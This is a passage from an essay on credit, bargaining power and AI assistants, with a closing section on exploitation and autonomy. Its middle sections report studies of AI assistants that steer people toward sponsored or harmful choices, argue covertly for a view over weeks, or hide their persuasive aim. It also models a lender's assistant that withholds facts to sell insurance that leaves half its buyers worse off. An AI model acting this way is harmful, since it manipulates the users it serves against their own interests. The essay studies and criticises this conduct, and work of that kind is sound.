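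The evidence that payday loans trap borrowers in debt is mixed. Bhutta and his colleagues found that the loans had little or no effect on borrowers' later credit scores or missed payments. But in *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (2011), Brian Melzer found that access to payday loans made it harder for low-income households to pay their mortgage, rent and utility bills. Credit reports often leave out rent and utility payments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

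In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with a large payday lender to test whether borrowers can predict their own future borrowing. The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the other three quarters predicted this correctly on average. Experts surveyed beforehand had expected borrowers to underestimate it much more. Most of these borrowers therefore kept taking expensive loans with realistic expectations about borrowing again, so better information alone would probably not have changed much.

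Poor alternatives are only part of the explanation. Borrowers were also willing to pay a significant premium for a reward that would encourage them to stay out of debt, which suggests that they expected to be tempted to borrow more than they wanted to in the long run. Allcott and colleagues estimated that a ban on payday loans would leave borrowers worse off, as one would expect if their other options are worse still.

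### Digital credit in Kenya

Poor people in Kenya were among the first to borrow through their phones. The 2021 work relies on Kevin Donovan and Emma Park's *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah* (2019), in which borrowers compared their situation to slavery. They described constant prompts to borrow, growing interest payments, and lenders who held large amounts of their personal data.

A study of M-Shwari, one of the most popular products, found more favourable results. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2021), Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack compared Kenyans whose credit scores were just high enough for a loan with those whose scores were just too low. About 34% of eligible people took a loan, and the loans did not replace other borrowing. Households with access to the loans were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed to pay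 for after a setback such as an illness.

These findings are compatible, because a loan can help most households through an emergency while leaving some of them in lasting debt, and one study of one product cannot show how borrowers fare with every other lender. A benefit to borrowers also does not prove that the price is fair. Ben gains 65 from his loan even though he pays 60 more than Ana does. To find out how much lenders gain from borrowers' lack of alternatives, researchers would need to compare fees with the lenders' costs and with what similar people pay when they have another lender available.

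### Paying with personal data

A lender may offer to judge borrowers with little or no credit history (those with "thin files") by other evidence, such as their browsing history, location or payments. Supporters say this gives more people access to credit. The 2021 work objects that the practice forces people without a credit history to give up more privacy than those who have one. The extra data may also reveal a person's race or gender more readily than a credit history would.

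In the bargaining model, lost privacy counts as part of a loan's price. Suppose Ana has a long credit history, but Ben has little and must let the lender see his contacts and movements to get a loan. If he would pay 40 to keep these private, a loan with a fee of 85 costs him the equivalent of 125. An auditor who compared only fees would miss almost a third of that cost. Ben's consent does not show that he cares little about privacy, because he would lose the loan if he refused.

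Data can also benefit a borrower. If Ben is reliable but cannot prove it from past loans, his payment records might persuade the lender that he is a good risk and reduce the cost of lending to him. The harder case is when the lender takes data simply because it can. Suppose Ben's contacts are worth only 10 to the lender. If the lender can charge whatever Ben will pay, it does better to charge 150 and leave his contacts alone than to take them and charge 110. But if a legal cap, for example, holds the fee at 60, Ben still gains 90 from the loan and will give up his contacts to get it. The lender then gains 10 from something that costs Ben 40.

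Lenders may not need the most intrusive data. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied customers of a German online shop. They found that simple information people leave when they visit or register on a website, such as their device type, predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score. Collecting this information is less invasive than reading someone's contacts, but customers may not realise they are supplying it, and an expensive phone may partly be a sign of income. An auditor could test which data a lender needs by removing each type from its model in turn. If removing location data changes hardly any decisions, the lender has little reason to require it from borrowers.

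### When AI agents bargain for people

In the example so far, only the lender has an AI system. Borrowers may soon send AI agents to negotiate for them, and some of these will be better than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three differences: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Good agents could widen the gap between rich and poor if only the rich have them, but widely available ones could narrow it by comparing prices and doing work that once required an expensive expert.

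The most realistic test of unequal agents is *Project Deal* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and did not know which they had. Employees exchanged goods only for one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

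People with the stronger model got better prices. On average, Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, but $38 when Haiku was. People also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. All these average differences were statistically significant, though some of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities rather than from better haggling.

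The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. The survey was too small to prove that nobody noticed, and it measured perceived fairness and satisfaction, not whether people suspected they had a worse agent. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap goods with colleagues. But the result is plausible, because people who see only their own deals have little to compare them with. Ben, for example, would see his fee of 85 but not Ana's fee of 25.

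Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. People may therefore be unable to make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain harder.

Simulations with older models found smaller losses for buyers than for sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real products such as cars, electronics and homes. The baseline was the deals made between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it. The seller's model also affected prices more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved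 the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If lending works the same way, a better agent for Ben would affect his fee less than a better agent for the lender would.

Weak agents could also harm their users more directly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases. This happened more often when the budget was low, so the users least able to afford overspending were most at risk of it.

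A more capable model does not always negotiate better terms, however. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones tended to get better terms, but this advantage was unreliable across companies. Alibaba's highly capable flagship kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models.

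The agents' patience mattered far more. Liang and Xu told both sides how much value each would lose if the deal took longer. These figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how the agents split the gain. This supports the argument from power, since someone who needs 500 this month cannot wait. Ben could tell his agent to bargain as though he were patient, but he would still be worse off if the loan came too late.

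Some models failed to use their advantages. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a house sale where the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, as Nash's bargaining solution predicts. The researchers then varied the strength of the models' outside options and the time pressure on them. When given details of the house and the local market, GPT-4.1-mini agreed on a median price of $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A lender using such a model might fail to exploit Ben's situation, but an agent working for Ana might also fail to use her credit union as leverage. Expecting the same of the much stronger models now in use would be risky.

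An agent can also weaken its user's position by revealing too much. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that negotiated matters such as refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. A simple rule-based agent won an average of 70% of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence revealing the worst terms the client would accept, the agent's share fell to zero, because the other side was programmed to offer exactly those terms. Agents using 17 AI models with publicly available weights revealed this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu made the other side harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit what they learn, so real losses may be smaller. In the loan example, an agent that told the lender Ben would pay 150 if he had to could, in the worst case, raise his fee from 85 to 150.

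*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that people with better agents could come to dominate people with worse ones, but also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. For Ben, an agent that searches widely may be more useful than one that haggles well. If it found another lender willing to charge him 60, his fee from the original lender would fall from 85 to 40, assuming equal skill. To reach 40 by haggling alone, he would have to win about 85% of the gain. But no agent can find him a second lender if nobody else will lend to him.

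## Why rational choice does not protect the party with less information

Ana can turn down a bad loan and use her credit union instead, but only if she can tell that the loan is bad. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars are good, and only their owners know which. Owners want at least 2,000 for a good car and 1,000 for a bad one, while buyers would pay up to 2,400 for a good car and 1,200 for a bad one. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 1,800. Owners of good cars therefore keep them, buyers realise that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to 1,200 or less. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly, but the good cars go unsold even though selling them would have benefited both sides.

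Akerlof's sellers cannot profit from knowing that a car is good, because buyers have no reason to believe them. A lender whose assistant advises borrowers is in a stronger position, because it can choose what they learn. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that someone who controls what a rational person learns can often steer that person without lying. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use and must report the results truthfully. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor wants convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants.

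### How to steer someone who reasons correctly

Suppose the lender sells payment insurance that suits 30 of every 100 borrowers. A borrower who buys it gains 1 if it suits them and loses 1 if it doesn't. Borrowers know this rate, but not whether the insurance suits them. The lender's assistant can tell from their records whether it does.

If the chance that the insurance suits a borrower is p, buying it gives them an average gain of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half, so a rational borrower buys only if the chance is at least one half. (We can assume that borrowers buy when the chance is exactly one half.) The lender has three obvious strategies:

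| What the assistant does | Policies sold | Total gain to 100 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 |
| Tells everyone the truth | 30 | 30 |
| Recommends the policy to the 30 it suits and 30 of the other 70 | 60 | 0 |

Without advice, each borrower has a 30% chance of benefiting and would lose 0.4 on average by buying, so nobody buys. With truthful advice, the 30 borrowers who would benefit buy and gain 1 each, an average of 0.3 across all 100 borrowers.

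The last strategy earns the lender the most. Borrowers who receive a recommendation know that the policy suits 30 of the 60 people who get one. Their chance of gaining is exactly one half, so all 60 buy. Thirty of them gain 1, thirty lose 1, and borrowers as a group gain nothing. No borrower has a false belief about the odds, including the other 40, who know that the policy does not suit them.

The lender can't sell to a 61st borrower this way. If the assistant recommended the policy to 61 people, it would suit only 30, slightly less than half, and rational borrowers would ignore every recommendation. More generally, rational people's beliefs must average to the true figure. Here 60% of borrowers believe the chance that the policy suits them is 0.5 and 40% believe it is 0, which averages 0.3. The largest share of borrowers who will buy is therefore 0.3 divided by the minimum chance they require.

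Under this formula, the lender can persuade more borrowers to buy unsuitable policies when each one does less harm. If a borrower lost 2 instead of 1 from an unsuitable policy, borrowers would require a two-thirds chance that the policy was suitable, and the lender could sell 45 policies. If the loss were only 0.5, they would require a one-third chance, and the lender could sell 90. In both cases, the gains and losses still cancel out.

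Rationality gives borrowers some protection, since on average they do no worse than if they had ignored the assistant. But the lender used its records to double its sales, when those records could have made borrowers better off by 30 in total. Half of the buyers also end up worse off.

An auditor could look for this strategy in the pattern of mistakes. An honest assistant with imperfect records would recommend insurance to some people who don't need it and fail to recommend it to some who do. The lender's assistant makes only the first kind of mistake, which leads to a sale. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, when a persuader uses the best strategy, people who choose what the persuader least wants can be certain that they are right.

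Sometimes the lender does best if the assistant says nothing. If the insurance suited 60 of 100 borrowers, all 100 would buy it without advice, and they would gain 20 in total. If the assistant told everyone the truth, the borrowers would gain 60, but the lender would lose 40 sales.

### What changes without the assumptions

The result depends on borrowers knowing the assistant's rule and the lender having to follow it. If the lender could break the rule, it would recommend insurance to everyone, since each sale earns money whatever the records show. Rational borrowers would expect this and ignore the advice, so the lender would sell nothing, compared with 60 sales when it has to follow the rule.

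Both law and reputation can bind a persuader. For example, the law requires a prosecutor to disclose evidence that helps the accused. Using an AI assistant may also help bind a lender, because the same instructions govern thousands of conversations and outsiders can compare the results, although the lender can quickly rewrite those instructions.

The lender does not even need to withhold any information. Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, explains that the outcome is the same if a persuader publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which results to reveal, as long as people can verify the results. For example, the lender could openly use a questionnaire too crude to separate the 30 borrowers who need insurance from 30 who don't, and then report every result honestly.

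Borrowers do best when the assistant can identify exactly whom the policy suits, can prove it, and cannot fake the proof. If borrowers know this, they will take a missing proof as a sign that the policy does not suit them, so only the 30 it suits will buy.

Borrowers do worst when they do not know the rule and trust the assistant completely. The assistant can then recommend insurance to all 100, who all buy it and lose an average of 0.4 each. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the lender cannot sell more than 60 policies to rational borrowers, however it communicates, but this limit does not protect people who misjudge the advice. Real borrowers seldom know an assistant's instructions, so the model probably understates the risk to trusting people. Suspicious people face a different loss because they ignore good advice along with bad.

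### What the lender gains from knowing the person

The lender can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about a feature on which the sponsored product does well. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits the answer without asking about another feature that matters more to the customer. Similarly, the lender's assistant could ask Ben whether he worries about losing his wages, but not whether his employer provides sick pay. The paper tests this method on simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how often real people would be misled.

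An adviser can profit more by knowing when someone is under strain, for example after a bereavement. Suppose borrowers normally want at least an even chance that a policy suits them, but would accept a one in three chance on the day their car breaks down. By waiting for that day, the lender can sell 90 policies per 100 borrowers instead of 60. If the real value of the policy has not changed, the 30 buyers it suits gain 1 each and the other 60 lose 1 each, an average loss of 0.3 across all 100 borrowers. An assistant that can see account balances and late-night logins might guess the right day quite well.

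Need does not always distort people's judgement, though. Someone whose employer has just cut their hours may have a good reason to want insurance, and offering it then could help. The lender could check whether people who buy during a crisis cancel more often once it has passed.

Personal information also helps a seller set prices. Suppose five borrowers value a policy at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and providing it costs the lender nothing. If the lender must charge everyone the same price, its most profitable price is 30. Three people buy, the lender earns 90, and the policy is worth a total of 30 more to the buyers than they paid. A lender that knew each person's valuation could charge each of them that amount, sell to all five and earn 150. The two people who valued the policy at less than 30 would now have insurance, but no buyer would be better off than if they had not bought it.

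Real sellers can only estimate what people will pay, and the effects are more mixed. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment with a recruitment website's business customers. They found that personalised prices would raise the firm's profits and leave customers worse off overall, although more than 60% of them would benefit.

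It is less clear that personal information makes arguments more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written political messages tailored to the reader were not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the wider evidence as conflicting. One team found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better, while another found only small effects. But most of this research is about opinions, and a lender can use what it knows to choose the product and the price as well as the wording.

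### How persuasive AI is

Borrowers in the insurance example consider only the odds, but real people also respond to how an assistant argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it:

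| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Many of them then spent another eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the AI had to write about as much as a debater and take as long over each reply, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it.

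Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. At full speed, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and groups that made more claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The rational borrowers in the insurance example know how far they can trust a recommendation, but these listeners did not. Their suspicions that their partner had made things up bore almost no relation to how much of what they heard was wrong.

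In the remaining experiment, AI raised money for Save the Children from people who had just earned a £1 bonus. It increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But talking with an AI does not always affect what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), more than 400 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change the amount.

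Persuasion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters a great deal in politics, where people may vote months after a conversation, but it is less reassuring for borrowers, who can sign an agreement within minutes and remain bound by it after they change their minds.

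The best evidence that AI persuasion is weaker in ordinary life comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, support for a basic income of $1,500 a month had moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points.

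The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. This lack of opportunity only partly explains its weaker effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that, on a broader measure of opinion, even people who heard the covert arguments moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. A few sentences in a chat about something else may persuade much less than a sustained argument.

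In a smaller test in the same study, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly presented it favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), compared with 0.03 for the eight weeks of covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation. This test is closer to a borrower's position, because people open a lender's app to discuss loans, so its assistant does not have to wait for the subject to come up.

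Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. His examples include elections, where a persuader first has to get people's attention. Covert persuasion can also drive users away. Participants in the eight-week study rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Ana could react the same way and go to her credit union, but Ben has no other lender.

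### Assistants with hidden commercial aims

Some automated advisers already have conflicts of interest with their customers. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of robo-advisers, which invest people's savings automatically. Many also earn money by selling their parent company's funds or keeping customers' spare cash in accounts that pay below-market interest. Defaults on these services can strongly influence customers' choices. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at one platform's default of 50%, and first-time users were the least likely to change it.

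Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well an assistant can sell. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading AI models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

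| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

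Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own. The effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the labels did not significantly weaken it. The AI was less persuasive when it concealed that it was promoting books, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page, and hardly anyone could tell which books it was promoting.

The assistants rarely made outright false claims, although they often embellished. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the models used, so this link may not be causal. A lender's assistant could easily use the same tactics. It might truthfully describe the credit union's loan as slower and needing more paperwork, but mention its much lower cost only briefly.

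These books were cheap and participants expected to receive them free, so people may be more careful with loans. But there is older evidence that presentation affects real borrowing. In *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters a South African lender sent to customers. Some changes, such as showing fewer example loans, increased demand about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter.

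Two experiments have tested biased assistants on financial choices. In one, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial decisions, about 60% of people's choices shifted towards a harmful option after they talked to an assistant with a hidden incentive. The paper reports both 28% and 36% for a neutral assistant, but the gap is large either way. The participants had no money at stake.

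Akbulut and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their plan. Some talked to an AI that secretly favoured one fund, while others read cards that were also one-sided. Those who talked to the AI were more likely than the card readers to reverse their view toward the fund it favoured and to stake their bonus.

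In both studies, manipulative tactics added little. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the model reversed people's views and got them to stake money about as often when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive as when it was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, a set of psychological tactics did not increase the share of harmful choices. A lender's assistant could therefore steer people even if the lender forbade it to lie to them or frighten them. The results depend on the subject, however. In a health task, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

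Advice can also strongly influence people without helping them much. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people responded substantially to an AI's recommendations about investing their pensions. The advice mainly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve their returns for a given level of risk.

Users may sometimes be able to defend themselves. In tests described in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short instruction from the user stopped all twelve AI models from favouring sponsored products, though harmful products remained a problem. Such an instruction helps only people who suspect a bias and know what to type.

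### Influence and loss of control

Changing someone's mind does not necessarily reduce their control over their decisions. If an assistant tells Ben that he already has sick pay and he decides against insurance, the assistant has influenced him by helping him choose well. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Either persuasion or manipulation could produce a 21-point shift in opinion.

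The insurance example does not fit neatly into this distinction. Of the 60 buyers, 30 would have refused if the assistant had told them what it knew, and it withheld this to make a sale. Someone could still argue that all 60 remain in control, because the assistant deceives nobody, borrowers can inspect the rule behind its advice, and the buyers knowingly accept an even bet. Yet the lender has arranged for the buyers' reasoning to produce the result it wants, without interfering with that reasoning.

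Satisfaction is poor evidence that people chose for themselves. When Sabour and colleagues studied financial decisions, 87% of people who used an assistant with a hidden incentive called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who used a neutral one. Salvi and colleagues used a better measure, offering people a dollar in exchange for their book. About a third kept the book, and this share did not differ significantly between people the AI had tried to persuade and people who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade.

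Most people who had wanted their book therefore still wanted it after learning how the AI had influenced them. This is some evidence that the steering did them little harm, but the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. A lender would instead promote the products that earn it the most, which may well be the ones that cost borrowers the most.

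A more direct test would compare what borrowers choose after using the lender's assistant with what similar borrowers choose when someone with nothing to sell gives them all the relevant facts. If 60 in 100 bought insurance in the first group and 30 in 100 in the second, steering would account for about half the first group's purchases. The researchers would also need to check which borrowers the insurance suited, because the two groups could buy the same number of policies even if the wrong people bought them in one group.

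## Does the failure count against autonomy or only against consent?

Ben pays 85 for a loan that costs the lender 20, and half the people who buy the lender's insurance end up worse off for it. All of them choose freely and rationally. Perhaps autonomy is the wrong goal when one side has much more power or information. Or perhaps these borrowers already had little autonomy, and their consent (their agreement to a particular deal) made this hard to see. Philosophers have defended four answers: that consent is enough, that autonomy takes more than rational consent, that the real wrong is unchecked power, and that people's welfare should sometimes come before their autonomy.

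### The case for respecting consent

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. In an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer distinguishes exploitation that harms its victim from exploitation that leaves both sides better off. His example of the second kind is a shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who would have paid $40 still gains $10 by buying. If the shop exploits this customer, it does so by charging too much for something the customer is glad to have.

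Ben's loan has the same structure. He has fewer options than anyone else in the example, and if a regulator banned the loan, he would lose the 65 he gains from it. The law does not force the lender to lend to him, so it seems odd to forbid a loan that both of them want. Wertheimer also points out that exclusion can be worse than exploitation, since people no one will employ may be worse off than people whose employers exploit them.

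Some philosophers go further and argue that such deals are not even wrong. They rely on what Richard (2021), in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, calls the nonworseness claim, that there is nothing wrong with a mutually beneficial job that the employer was free not to offer. Applied to Ben, the argument runs:

1. The lender has no duty to lend to Ben, so it would do nothing wrong by refusing him.
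2. Lending to him at 85 is better for him than refusing, and he agrees to it.
3. If one act is permissible, another act that is better for everyone affected, and to which they all agree, cannot be wrong.
4. So lending to Ben at 85 is not wrong.

Critics usually attack step 3. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children about to be crushed. A passer-by could save one or both, but would lose both arms either way. Most people think the passer-by is allowed to stay away, but that it would be wrong to go in and save only one child, since the passer-by could save the other without further harm. If so, an act can be wrong even though it is better for everybody than a permissible one. Similarly, the lender may be free to refuse Ben and still be wrong to lend at 85 when it could lend at 40 and make a profit.

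This reply is awkward because, if refusing is permissible and lending at 85 is wrong, a lender determined never to charge less apparently ought to refuse Ben, which would hurt him. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, avoids part of this difficulty by defending the view that an employer can wrong a worker through a deal that benefits them both, even though outsiders may have good reason not to stop it.

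Wertheimer agrees that they are separate. He rejects the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a wrong of this kind is bad for nobody. Suppose two patients need blood, and the only blood available is compatible with just one of them. Giving it to that patient is bad for nobody, because the other could not have used it. But the shop could have sold the shovel for $15, and the customer is $15 worse off than if it had. Wertheimer adds that the law might step in without hurting the buyer when the buyer doesn't know a better deal exists, or when the seller is a monopolist who would still sell if the law forbade the high price.

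On this account, Ben's autonomy and consent may both be sound. Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, argues that exploitation can occur without any defect in consent, and that a defect such as ignorance or coercion does not always make a deal exploitative. If he is right, a lender could perfect its explanations and consent forms and still exploit people.

### What makes the price unfair

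At 85, Ben and the lender gain 65 each, which is why the loan can look fair. The equal split also rules out the most obvious argument that the lender exploits Ben, which is that it takes most of the gain.

The division of the gain is a poor test of exploitation. In an example from a later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain and the seller 0.1%. If whoever got the larger share were the exploiter, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, which is absurd.

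Splitting the gain equally fails for another reason. Suppose a tourist whose hotel room has just been burgled has to sell her phone at once. She would accept $100, and the only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, so an equal split sets the price at $150. With more time, she might have got as much as $1,000. An equal split takes each side's situation as given, even when a theft has made it worse. The fee of 85 likewise takes as given that Ben will lose 150 without the loan.

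Wertheimer suggests asking what the price would be in a competitive market where buyers were well informed and under no special pressure. For Ben's loan, it would be a little over 20. This helps, but not all pressure makes a price unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich and has no complaint. They would have more reason to complain if somebody had stolen their lunch, or if they were starving. How much the pressure matters seems to depend on how severe it is and where it came from. A luck egalitarian would therefore want to know why Ben cannot use the credit union before calling his fee unfair.

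In 1695, John Locke distinguished between prices that reflect general scarcity and prices that depend on one buyer's desperation, a distinction that suits personalised pricing well. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies. But if anchors usually sold for 100 pounds, it would be unjust to charge 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. By Locke's standard, the lender may raise everyone's fee when money is tight, but it may not have its assistant find out that Ben has nowhere else to go and quote him 85 for that reason.

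### Autonomy as a relation between people

Anyone who thinks Ben's choice was autonomous probably assumes that autonomy requires only reasoning well and acting without being threatened or lied to. Philosophers who hold that autonomy is relational think this account leaves out most of what people want when they want to run their own lives.

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel and colleagues discuss the philosopher Marina Oshana's account of autonomy alongside John Christman's. Oshana describes a woman who has chosen to be the "angel of the house". She defers to her husband, has no say in the family's money or other major decisions, and has never acquired the skills she would need to live differently. She has thought about her values, does not believe herself inferior, and finds her life wholly satisfying. Oshana holds that the woman still lacks autonomy, because other people have the power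 to manage her life and she does not.

Oshana contrasts the angel of the house with a woman who has money, education and a successful career but would much prefer to live as the angel does. Oshana still counts this second woman as autonomous, because she is in a position to change her life.

Christman, who requires only competence and authentic values for autonomy, would disagree about at least one of these women. He thinks social conditions matter a great deal, but only as causes that affect a person's autonomy, as when an oppressive upbringing damages it. Oshana thinks suitable social relations are part of what it is to be autonomous.

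She calls what the angel of the house lacks substantive independence. It has several parts:

- enough social and psychological security not to be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary actions
- freedom to hold values and pursue interests that more powerful people don't share, without reprisal
- enough financial independence that nobody controls the person through money
- freedom from misinformation that curtails the person's control over their life

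Ben's position is weak on the third, because he depends on one firm for money he needs this month. The insurance buyers come close to failing the fourth, although the assistant only withholds what it knows and never misinforms them.

Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between Oshana and Christman. They think autonomy depends on both a person's mind and their circumstances, and that people using either account will usually find the same wrongs but explain them differently. For example, a person raised under oppression might absorb its values and never feel alienated from them. This person has a complaint based on autonomy under both accounts. Christman has to call the person autonomous, but he can still object to the upbringing because such upbringings tend to alienate people. Oshana can object directly to the limits that oppression imposes.

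If this is right, rational consent is a poor sign that someone has autonomy when power and information are unequal, but this does not show that autonomy is a bad goal.

Ben is still entitled to decide whether to borrow, though, because this failure does not show that he lacks autonomy as a person. Feinberg distinguished the capacity for self-government from its successful exercise. A hostage keeps the capacity while locked up and can use it again on release. Rubel and colleagues also distinguish control over a particular matter from control over a whole life. An employee whose boss ignores her requests for different projects lacks control over her work, even if she runs the rest of her life as she likes. Ben similarly has little control over one matter, how he borrows this month.

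### Whether autonomy becomes another name for justice

A serious objection to building social conditions into autonomy is that it makes "autonomy" another name for justice. If people count as autonomous only when others treat them fairly, the word no longer explains anything. The lender would wrong Ben by leaving him without autonomy, but he would lack autonomy only because the lender treats him unfairly. The definition would also make it impossible for autonomy to fail as a goal, since a defender could answer every bad result by saying that real autonomy was missing. And it would hide conflicts between autonomy and justice. A law that limits what Ben may borrow might be just and still reduce his control over his life, but nobody could describe it that way if justice and autonomy were the same thing.

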